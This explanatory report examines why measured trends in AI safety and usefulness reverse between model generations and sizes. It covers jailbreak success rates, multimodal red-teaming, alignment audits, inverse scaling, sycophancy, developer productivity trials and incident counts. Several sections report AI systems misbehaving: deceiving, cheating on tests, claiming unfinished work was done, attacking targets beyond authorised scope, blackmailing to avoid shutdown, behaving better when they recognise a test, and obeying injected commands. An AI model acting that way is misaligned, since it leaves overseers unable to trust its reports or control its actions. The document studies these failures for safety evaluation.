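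The fixed prompts give better evidence that the differences between generations are not due to chance. On these prompts, Gemma 3's rate differs from Gemma 2's and from Gemma 4's by more than three standard errors. However, the standard errors account only for chance in the choice of prompts, not for mistakes by the judge.

The judge is a small language model with 8 billion parameters. A larger model reviewed 52 of the answers and confirmed 34 of the 46 that the small one had labelled harmful. Labelling mistakes could create a false reversal only if they were more common for Gemma 3 than for the adjacent generations. That is possible, because misinformation accounts for about 9 of the 14.7 points by which the rate rose from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, and the larger model confirmed only 6 of the 9 harmful labels it reviewed in that category.

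Success rates fell from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 but did not return to the old pattern either. Success on cybercrime prompts dropped from 83% to 2%, but success on misinformation prompts was still 53%, compared with 17% for Gemma 2. Gemma 4's misinformation figure varied widely between searches.

Mitra also tried the prompts found for each generation on the other three. On Gemma 3, they succeeded at most 6.7% of the time. Reusing prompts that had succeeded 19% of the time on Gemma 2 would have made Gemma 3 look much safer, but a new search showed that it was less safe.

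### Human ratings of the same 726 prompts

Both of these studies rely on AI judges, but Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) used human judges in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. They gave 726 prompts, written by 26 professional testers, to two generations of models from four companies, and collected 82,256 ratings of how harmful the answers were. Half of the prompts were text only, and half combined text with an image. The table shows attack success rates for the older and newer model of each family.

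| Family | All prompts | Text only | With an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Large | 62% → 55% | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% |

For GPT and Qwen, whether safety results improved or worsened between generations depends on the type of prompt. GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-4o on text and much worse on images, so a text-only test would have shown an improvement.

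These values come from the paper's appendix, but the main text gives different ones for the older models. It lists GPT-4o's rates as 4% on text and 7% with images, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's as below 3%. With those figures, the rises for GPT and Claude would be larger, and Qwen would no longer show an overall fall. The direction of the change for GPT and Claude is therefore more certain than its size.

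The raters also changed, from 17 people in the first phase to 12 in the second. A stricter second group would have raised the results for all four families, so it could explain part of the rise in two families but not the fall in the other two. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), which covers the first phase, reports that agreement among the raters varied from model to model.

Another explanation for the rises is that the newer GPT and Claude models refused less often. Ford and colleagues count a refusal as harmless, so the attack success rate can rise even when a smaller share of a model's answers is harmful. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 prompts and gives 10 harmful answers to the other 20, while its successor refuses 50 and gives 20 harmful answers to the other 50. The attack success rate doubles from 10% to 20%, although the harmful share of the answers falls from 50%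 to 40%. The rise still matters for misuse, because the successor gives twice as many harmful answers to the same prompts.

### Developers' own assessments

AI companies test their own models before release. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, considers automated auditing the best available measure, though a very imperfect one. In these audits, an AI agent tries to get the tested model to misbehave, for example by threatening to shut it down, and another model judges the result. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did much better than the Claude 4 models from May, and that Claude Opus 4.5, from November, did better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. According to AEI's *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, xAI was an exception.

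Leike also describes misaligned behaviour rising in 2025 before it fell. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 often lied or cheated on programming tests, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception. He became worried enough to write an internal memo, which he says did not age well. The early evidence comes from separate tests, so no single series shows both the rise and the fall. Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR.AI, was less reassured at the end of the year. His *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025) describes deception, cheating and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) severe enough to force companies to withdraw models.

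Anthropic also rates each model's overall alignment risk, meaning the risk that the model causes serious harm by acting against its developers' intentions, and these ratings moved the other way. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes that model's rating as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rated the risk very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties.

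Risk can rise even as behaviour improves, because risk also depends on how much damage a model could do. If a new model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but does three times as much harm each time, the expected harm increases by half. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far but gave it a higher risk rating than earlier models.

A rating in words is coarse and easy to misread. The rating stayed at "very low" through all of these changes. The system card summary for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 first gave the risk as "low", and Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the rest of the document. A chart of the summary ratings would have shown a rise and then a fall, neither of which happened.

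### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI found a regression in internal tests in September 2026. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond the tasks users had authorised (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI has not published the rates, so outsiders cannot tell how large the regression was.

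GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had already done worse than older models in one outside test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave OpenAI models simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted how often they attacked targets outside the permitted scope. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives rates of 0% for GPT-5.5, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate rose with each version, though AISI gave GPT-5.5 a smaller set of tests and tested all three models without OpenAI's usual safeguards.

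Decisions like OpenAI's can bias the public data. If companies hold back the models that do worst, the released models look safer than the full set the companies trained. Epoch AI was already testing a GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A chart that goes straight from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 would leave out the regression between them, much as a frontier series leaves out models that don't set a new record.

### Is alignment improving?

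Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, argues that more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. In the same blog post, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), he writes that alignment is improving too slowly for the growing stakes, and that dishonesty and cheating remain unsolved. His graphs illustrate intuitions rather than data.

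Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* draws on experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to dispute the favourable picture. On long, difficult tasks that are hard to check, the models claimed to have finished when they had not, played down problems and sometimes cheated without saying so. In one case, an agent ran a setup script that printed error messages, and then reported only that the job was done. On some kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. Anthropic's published assessments had led the author to expect much better behaviour.

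This is one researcher's experience without systematic counts, and the researcher acknowledges using the models in unusual ways. It is still useful evidence because developers' tests are least likely to cover such uses. It is also consistent with a fall in the measured rates, since a rate can fall and still be high. The disagreement is about whether the falling rates reflect behaviour outside the tests. Companies train their models to do well on the alignment measures they have, and Redwood Research doubts how far the gains carry over to other work. Mythos Preview had not improved on cheating at impossible tasks, which it did about 20% of the time despite instructions not to, roughly as often as earlier models.

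Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks unfinished than Opus 4.5 but cheated more. The author had begun to assign harder tasks around the time Opus 4.6 came out, which may explain much of the cheating.

### Why the rates change direction

Developers change how they train models between generations, and changes made for other reasons can affect safety. Mitra suspects that adding image processing to Gemma 3 disrupted its earlier safety training. Gemma 4 can also process images and was the safest of the four, so the ability itself does not make a model unsafe. A different mix of training data or Gemma 3's greater capability could equally explain the result, and the models also grew with each generation. Changes intended to improve safety can work quickly. Anthropic added training material against harmful behaviour by agents, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, and Leike reports that the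 measured rate of such behaviour has been close to zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. He notes that it would be just as easy to push a model towards malicious behaviour.

New abilities can also create new ways to fail. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less "lazy", meaning it left tasks unfinished less often. A persistent agent may use an outside service without permission in a situation where a less persistent one would have given up at the first obstacle. A low rate of misbehaviour can therefore partly reflect a lack of ability. On ODCV-Bench, Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest misalignment rate of the 12 current models but one of the highest average severity scores. Many of its other runs must have scored 1 or 2, and under the scoring guide a 2 is mainly for negligence or failing to finish. A more capable successor could show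 a higher misalignment rate simply because it completes more of what it attempts.

The test itself can change, as it did when Mitra redefined a successful attack and when Ford and colleagues replaced some of their raters. Even if the tasks stay the same, they become easier for newer models. This matters because Redwood Research argues that misbehaviour is most common on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, and that limit moves past a fixed set of tasks as models improve. Suppose every model misbehaves on 30% of the tasks that are hard for it and 2% of the others. If half of the tasks are hard for the old model, its overall rate is 16%. If only a tenth are hard for the new one, its rate is 4.8%. The measured rate falls by 70%, even though the new model behaves no better than the old one on tasks that are hard for it. Replacing the old tasks with harder ones would fix this but would make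 the new results difficult to compare with the old.

### When a model recognises the test

A falling rate is also misleading if models increasingly notice that they are being tested and behave better for that reason. This is called *evaluation awareness*. If a model misbehaves at a rate *r* when it takes the situation to be real, recognises a share *a* of the tests and never misbehaves in those, the measured rate is

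measured rate = (1 − *a*) · *r*

Suppose an old model has an *r* of 10% and recognises 20% of the tests (*a*), while its successor has an *r* of 12% and recognises 60%. The measured rate falls from 8% to 4.8%, although the newer model behaves worse in real use. We could correct for this by dividing by 1 − *a*, but *a* is hard to measure because a model may recognise a test without writing that it suspects one.

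There is some evidence that test awareness was not the main cause of Claude Opus 4.5's improvement. Anthropic removed a training dataset after finding that it made the model much more aware of tests. Leike reports that the final model was both much less aware and much less misaligned, whereas the measured rate of bad behaviour should have risen if awareness had only been hiding it. Anthropic may also have changed other parts of the training at the same time. Leike concludes that awareness explains only a small part of the progress during 2025, but he can't say whether the same holds for other companies' models.

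Later models are harder to assess. According to Zvi, Claude Opus 4.8 more often mentioned being tested than Opus 4.7 and Mythos did, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's "very low" rating is more confident than the evidence allows, because the rating relies on evaluations that the system card's findings call into question. The post does not claim that the model is unsafe.

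Test awareness can also raise a measured rate, if a model takes more liberties because it believes the situation isn't real. AISI noted that this might have affected its results for GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes recognised that an attack was out of scope but went ahead because it considered the attack harmless. Researchers therefore need to know both how often a model recognises a test and how it behaves when it does. Barak warns that even measuring alignment would be hard if models began to hide their aims deliberately, though he sees little sign of this so far.

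## Behaviour that worsens and then improves with model size

Within one model family, safety results can change direction with model size as well as from one generation to the next. Researchers call it *inverse scaling* when larger models do worse on a task than smaller models trained in much the same way, and *U-shaped scaling* when results get worse up to some size and then improve.

### A contest for tasks that larger models get wrong

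The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest in 2022, offered up to $100,000 for a task on which language models did worse as their size increased. Entrants tested their tasks on GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the entries on other model families, including unreleased ones, to exclude tasks that exploited a quirk of GPT-3. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions and that 11 won third prizes of $5,000. No entry won a higher prize, mainly because none showed convincingly that the failure would matter in real use.

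Swapping the right and wrong answers of an easy test can produce inverse scaling, so the organisers hired people to answer a sample of each winning task. Their answers matched the official ones at least 98% of the time.

In Hindsight Neglect, one of the winners, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5. The correct answer is no, because such a bet loses $46.70 on average. The prompt begins with ten solved examples in which good bets always won and bad bets always lost, so a model can answer all ten correctly by looking only at the outcome.

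Another winning task, Redefine, gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. In one example, the model must give the first digit of π after the prompt redefines π as 462. The correct answer is 4, but larger models answered 3 more often. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt.

### Results from a larger family

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models, which have 1 billion to 540 billion parameters, on the eleven tasks. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the ten tasks scored by accuracy.

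| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect (judge a bet by its odds) | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs (round to significant figures) | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens (check a logical conclusion) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction (copy a sentence, errors included) | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
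| Memo Trap (give a famous quote a new ending) | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Negation QA (answer a question containing "not") | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Redefine (use a symbol's new meaning) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown (pick the fact that adds information) | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Pattern Matching Suppression (break a repeating pattern) | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
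| Repetitive Algebra (solve an equation after misleading examples) | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive |

As model size increased, performance worsened and then improved on six tasks, improved throughout on one, and kept worsening on four. One of those four, Prompt Injection, uses a different measure from the other tasks. In that task, a model must repeat a sentence that contains a command without obeying it. The score is a loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct continuation.

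Scores can turn upward without returning to their earlier level. Of the six U-shaped tasks, only Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs have a higher score at 540 billion parameters than at 1 billion. McKenzie and colleagues raise this objection about three of the other four. The starting score on the remaining task, Modus Tollens, is misleading because the correct answer to every question is "yes", so a small model that always says yes scores 100% without using any logic.

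Labelling a trend inverse or U-shaped also involves some judgement. On Prompt Injection, the loss went from 0.3 to 1.8, 2.2 and 1.7 as PaLM grew. Wei and colleagues call this trend inverse despite the improvement at the largest size, but they call Memo Trap U-shaped because of a similar late improvement. Four model sizes are too few for a formal test of U-shape to settle such cases.

### How a misleading cue can produce the U-shape

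Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier *distractor task*, which leads to the wrong answer. In Hindsight Neglect, the distractor task is to judge a bet by its outcome. In their account, small models can do neither task and guess. Medium models can do only the distractor task, so they score worse than guessing, and accuracy recovers when large models learn the real task.

| Model | Solves the real task | Follows the cue | Guesses | Accuracy |
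|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Medium | 0% | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| Large | 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% |

A straight line through the first two scores falls by 40 points per step, so it predicts complete failure for the large model, which in fact scores 90%. If *s* is the share of questions that a model solves and *c* the share on which it follows the cue, then

accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)/2 = (1 + *s* − *c*)/2

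Accuracy falls while *c* grows faster than *s*, and rises once *s* grows faster. *s* is zero in the small and medium models, so their scores can't be used to predict when *s* will start to rise.

Two models can also have the same accuracy for different reasons. A model that always guesses scores 50%, and so does one that solves half the questions and follows the cue on the rest. PaLM's 1-billion and 62-billion-parameter models have almost the same score on Hindsight Neglect. If this explanation is right, the smaller model mostly guessed, while the larger one solved some questions and followed the cue on others.

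Wei and colleagues call the explanation speculative and did not test it directly, but some results support it. The 8-billion-parameter model scored only 20% on Hindsight Neglect, far below chance. The formula then gives *c* − *s* = 0.6, so the model followed the cue on at least 60% of the questions. The Redefine results fit less well, because the smallest models in every family scored above 50%, which they could not have done by guessing alone.

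When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to each prompt, all four inverse trends became U-shaped or flat, as we would expect if an example shows the model which task is intended. But the effect depended on the example. On Pattern Matching Suppression, the largest model's score rose from 0.1% to 24.4% with a randomly chosen example for each question, but only to 0.2% when every question had the same example. Adding written-out reasoning to that fixed example raised the score to 52.2%.

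### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Reasoning helped PaLM on most of these tasks, but longer reasoning can make a model less accurate. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which the same model does worse when it reasons for longer. (Test-time compute is another name for inference compute.) In one task, the model has to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange and includes irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to 85–90% when it reasoned at length.

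Gema and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled version, they requested a certain amount of reasoning. In the natural version, they set no amount, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The controlled version is a better test of whether longer reasoning causes errors, because in the natural version a confused model might write more. Claude Opus 4 did worse with longer reasoning in both versions. On questions with five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning got longer in the natural version, but there was no such fall in the controlled version. R1's long answers may therefore be a result of its confusion rather than the cause of its errors.

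In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it solved examples largely corrected this. In the controlled version of the logic puzzles, its accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as Gema and colleagues requested more reasoning.

Longer reasoning affected models' safety answers differently. On multiple-choice questions about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4's rate of accepting it fell from 60% to 47% with longer reasoning, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%. These questions measured stated preferences and did not test whether the models would try to avoid being shut down. Most results on the other 14 safety tasks were flat or noisy.

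Gema and colleagues designed their main tests to expose failures, so the results do not show how common such failures are. Longer reasoning did little harm on ordinary arithmetic tests. It also mostly helped or made no difference when they gave nine of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, so a task that gets harder for larger models does not necessarily get harder with more reasoning.

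*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a similar turning point, in which accuracy first rises with the length of reasoning, then falls as the output becomes unstable and repetitive. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation works best when it produces different approaches and there is a reliable way to choose among them, and that the benefit does not come from length itself.

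Training can move the turning point or remove it. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an untrained audio model's performance collapsed with longer reasoning. After training that rewarded reasoning quality, performance instead rose to a peak of 76.5%. The models that Gema and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their successors may behave differently. On TasteVal, for example, Claude Opus 5.0 did far better at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest.

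### Sycophancy in larger and smaller Gemini models

The effect of size can also change between generations. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight versions of Google's Gemini for sycophancy, using 350 prompts that invite a model to flatter the user or agree with something false. One of the eight, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also the main judge and scored each answer from 1 (neutral, or an appropriate refusal) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement). In one prompt, the user claimed to have invented a new colour and asked the model to call it a breakthrough. The model's answer, which called the user a visionary and mentioned Leonardo da Vinci, scored 5.

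In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash. In generation 3.0, Pro was slightly less sycophantic than Flash. These averages combine three conditions, and in two of them Keough added instructions to challenge false claims. The table also shows the scores for requests for praise without such instructions.

| Prompts | Generation | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
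| All prompts and conditions | 2.5 | 1.71 | 1.94 |
| All prompts and conditions | 3.0 | 1.53 | 1.46 |
| Requests for praise, no added instructions | 2.5 | 3.66 | 4.15 |
| Requests for praise, no added instructions | 3.0 | 2.64 | 3.19 and 3.29 (two versions) |

On requests for praise, Pro was still more sycophantic than Flash in generation 3.0, by at least as much as before. These figures cover only one of seven kinds of prompt and are less precise than the overall averages. But they do show that the reversal in those averages depends on the mix of prompts and conditions, so someone worried about flattery could not conclude that the larger model had become the safer choice.

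The overall differences are also small in practice. The judge almost always gave a 1, 3 or 5, so a difference of 0.23 is equivalent to about 11 or 12 answers in 100 scoring 3 instead of 1. The later difference of 0.07 is equivalent to about 3 or 4 in 100. By comparison, a short instruction to put truth above agreement lowered the average score for all models from 2.21 to 1.16.

Keough used a rank-based test and reports that both differences between Pro and Flash are statistically significant. The test treats all answers as independent, but they are not, because every model received the same prompts. A rough calculation from the averages puts the difference in generation 3.0 at less than twice its standard error. It is therefore fairly clear that Pro's overall disadvantage disappeared, but not that it became an advantage.

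Human ratings only weakly support the severity scale. On 73 answers that people also rated, the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.23. The five raters were Keough, three family members and one other person from the same circle. The judge also scored its own answers, although Keough found no sign that it favoured its own generation.

### Do bad trends cure themselves with scale?

The PaLM results could suggest that developers need only wait for larger models to overcome the failures of medium ones. This was true for some tasks. PaLM still showed inverse scaling on Into the Unknown, but McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 did well on it. GPT-4 was also nearly perfect on Modus Tollens.

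Performance on the Memo Trap task was U-shaped across PaLM models, yet GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model, so recovery in one model family doesn't reliably predict recovery in another. The Inverse Scaling Prize also selected tasks on which models had been getting worse, and many of them were artificial puzzles. The reversals on six of its eleven tasks are therefore weak evidence of how often a harmful trend in ordinary use would reverse.

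Newer models still show inverse scaling on some tasks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found it on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems, in families that include models with up to 405 billion parameters. Some of these cases could be chance. If we tossed 1,485 fair coins ten times each, about 81 would come up heads at least eight times. Chance is a less likely explanation when the same failure recurs across model families. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, lists 13 types of task with inverse scaling in at least three of four families, including one, reasoning about several views of a scene, with inverse scaling in all four.

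Nobody had a method for predicting the model size at which a trend would turn, if it did. PaLM scored lowest at 8 billion parameters on three of the U-shaped tasks and at 62 billion on the other three. Training compute did not predict the turn any better. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model had already begun to recover on Hindsight Neglect, while DeepMind's models showed strong inverse scaling with up to almost twice as much compute.

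The suspected cause of a failure did not indicate whether performance would recover in larger models. McKenzie and colleagues attributed the failures on four tasks to a distractor task, and those on four others to knowledge from training overriding the prompt. In each group, PaLM's performance worsened and then improved with model size on two tasks but not on the other two. They had considered a recovery plausible for the first group and harder to predict for the second.

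Trends can also turn for the worse. The Prompt Injection task asks a model to repeat a sentence that contains a command. In several model families, results improved until training compute reached about 10²¹ operations and then deteriorated. The smallest models could not do the task, medium-sized models learned to repeat the sentence, and larger ones began to obey the command. A developer who had tested only the small and medium-sized models would have expected larger models to be safer.

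A better result from a newer, larger model does not prove that size caused the improvement, because training methods also change, sometimes for the worse. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic had fine-tuned with human feedback showed stronger inverse scaling on the Resisting Correction task, even though such training is meant to make models follow instructions.

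## Reversals caused by a change in who or what is counted

Some indicators of AI's effects depend on programmers agreeing to join a trial, journalists reporting an accident, or companies answering a questionnaire. If a different group takes part the next time, or researchers change the questions, the indicator can change direction even if nothing else has changed. Such differences may explain some or all of the apparent reversals in three series, on programmers' productivity, AI incidents and the openness of AI companies.

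### Two trials with programmers

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers and found that the tools slowed them down. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

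Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the developers described the tasks before the coin flip, they could not save the easy ones for AI. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free to use no AI at all. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported their own working times. The effect of AI is

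*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

AI increased the time tasks took by an estimated 19%, so a task that took 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 with it. Before the trial, the developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%.

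*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 others joined from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks, with AI again allowed or forbidden at random, but this time they were paid $50 an hour.

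| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates changed from a slowdown to a speed-up, but both later intervals include zero, so the second trial alone does not show that AI saved time. The evidence that the effect changed is somewhat stronger. Assuming the trials are independent and the intervals are 95% intervals, the gap between +19% and −18% is about 2.3 times its standard error, and the gap between +19% and −4% is about 2.1 times.

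The group of developers changed in both comparisons. The +19% covers all 16 original developers, while the −18% covers only the ten who came back, and AI may have slowed those ten less than the others in the first trial. The new developers worked on different projects. Becker and colleagues had considered the size and strict quality standards of the first trial's projects as possible reasons for the slowdown, so a move to smaller projects could make AI look more useful even if the tools hadn't improved.

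### Why METR distrusts its second trial

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But METR (2026) calls the trial "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, mainly because developers increasingly chose whether to take part and which tasks to submit.

More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, so the trial lacked the people who expected the most from AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR thinks the cut in pay made this selection worse. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

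Suppose, for example, that developers have 100 tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60, so it saves 20% overall. If developers hold back half of the 40 tasks on which AI helps, the remaining 80 tasks take 160 hours without AI and 140 with it, so the measured saving is 12.5%.

This kind of selection makes AI look less useful than it is, so it could hide a change from slowdown to speed-up but could not easily falsely suggest one. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on AI's benefit.

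Errors in recorded time are harder to interpret because they can make the total too high or too low. Developers who use several AI agents often work on one task while an agent works on another. A developer who supervises three agents for an hour might record the full hour for each task, making the recorded time three times the actual time. Another might record only the minutes spent writing instructions and leave out the time spent waiting, even if they did nothing else while they waited.

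These problems will probably grow. Like METR's task suite, the trial becomes less informative as AI improves, in this case because fewer developers will agree to work without AI.

### Other ways to measure the speed-up

METR has tried several methods that do not require anyone to give up AI. In one exploratory analysis, METR (2026) used 5,305 records of work done with the coding agent Claude Code by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Depending on the person, the estimated time was about 1.5 to 13 times the time actually spent. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound and thinks the true gain in productivity is much smaller.

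Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. One reason for the difference is that people use AI to make things they would not otherwise have made. For example, a researcher can quickly build an interactive dashboard that may not matter much to the project. Dividing the time it would have taken without AI by the time it took with AI then gives a large gain in speed.

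The survey also shows no reversal. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. METR's first trial was under way in March 2025, and its developers were slower with AI while believing they were faster. Both results could be correct, because the survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed. But the respondents may have overestimated the benefit of AI, as the developers in the trial did.

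METR has other reasons to doubt the answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions about value. METR could check the published work of two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. It was equally sceptical of the twelvefold gains that Anthropic's staff reported.

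METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoids self-reports and gives everyone the same work. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

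Participants could not hold back tasks in this pilot, and nobody had to work without AI. But METR compared two AI models rather than work with and without AI, so the 1.8 figure cannot be added to the series that began with +19%. It also comes from a single task. As with TasteVal's compute multiplier, a large time saving may correspond to a small improvement in the final result.

The known selection bias works against finding a speed-up, so AI has probably gone from slowing experienced developers down to speeding them up. The size of the speed-up remains unclear.

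### Counting AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects documented cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024, compared with fewer than 100 a year until 2022. According to the security blog RockCyber, the previous edition put the 2024 figure 56.4% above the 2023 figure, which implies about 149 incidents in 2023. The count therefore grew at a nearly constant rate of about 55% a year in 2024 and 2025.

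Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, describes the database as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. People submit reports, and editors decide whether AI was sufficiently involved. Stanford HAI considers its records more reliable than automated ones. It also notes that editors add records slowly and that the database covers English-language media and prominent cases best.

The count therefore depends on the editors' work as well as on events. The database gained 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). It gained another 109 in the following three months, but many of these were older (AI Incident Database, 2026). During that period, an editor was searching news sources in the Balkans and elsewhere in south-eastern Europe for cases the database had missed. The totals are almost identical, perhaps because they reflect how many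 cases the editors can process in three months, though two totals are too few to be sure.

Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that counts for past years change when editors add older cases. This can create a false downturn at the end of the series. Suppose 100 incidents happen every year, and editors record 70 in the same year, 20 in the next and 10 in the year after. At the end of the fourth year, the chart shows 100, 100, 90 and 70. The decline in years three and four will disappear once editors add the missing incidents, but a new one will appear in the latest years.

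Similarly, a dip in an earlier year, such as 2022, may mean that there were fewer incidents or that editors found fewer of them, and researchers cannot tell which from the yearly totals. They could investigate using the AI Incident Database's list of new additions and its data on how long after each incident the first report appeared.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically searches news in many languages, and it also shows the recent rise. It found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. Both series have risen sharply, so the habits of one group of editors are unlikely to fully explain the increase. But both rely on news reports, so both would also rise if journalists wrote more about AI.

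### Why a count is not a rate

Even a complete count would not show whether AI systems are becoming safer, because people use them much more than they did a few years ago. The number of recorded incidents is

recorded incidents = use × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

If incidents double while use grows fivefold, incidents per use fall by 60%, since 2/5 is 0.4. The count rises while the rate falls. The same doubling could also have quite different causes:

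| Use | Incidents per use | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows fivefold | Fall by 60% | Unchanged | Double |
| Grows fivefold | Fall by 80% | Doubles | Double |
| Doubles | Unchanged | Unchanged | Double |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Doubles | Double |

The number of incidents recorded in the AI Index rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. Recorded incidents per use therefore fell only if use grew by more than 55%.

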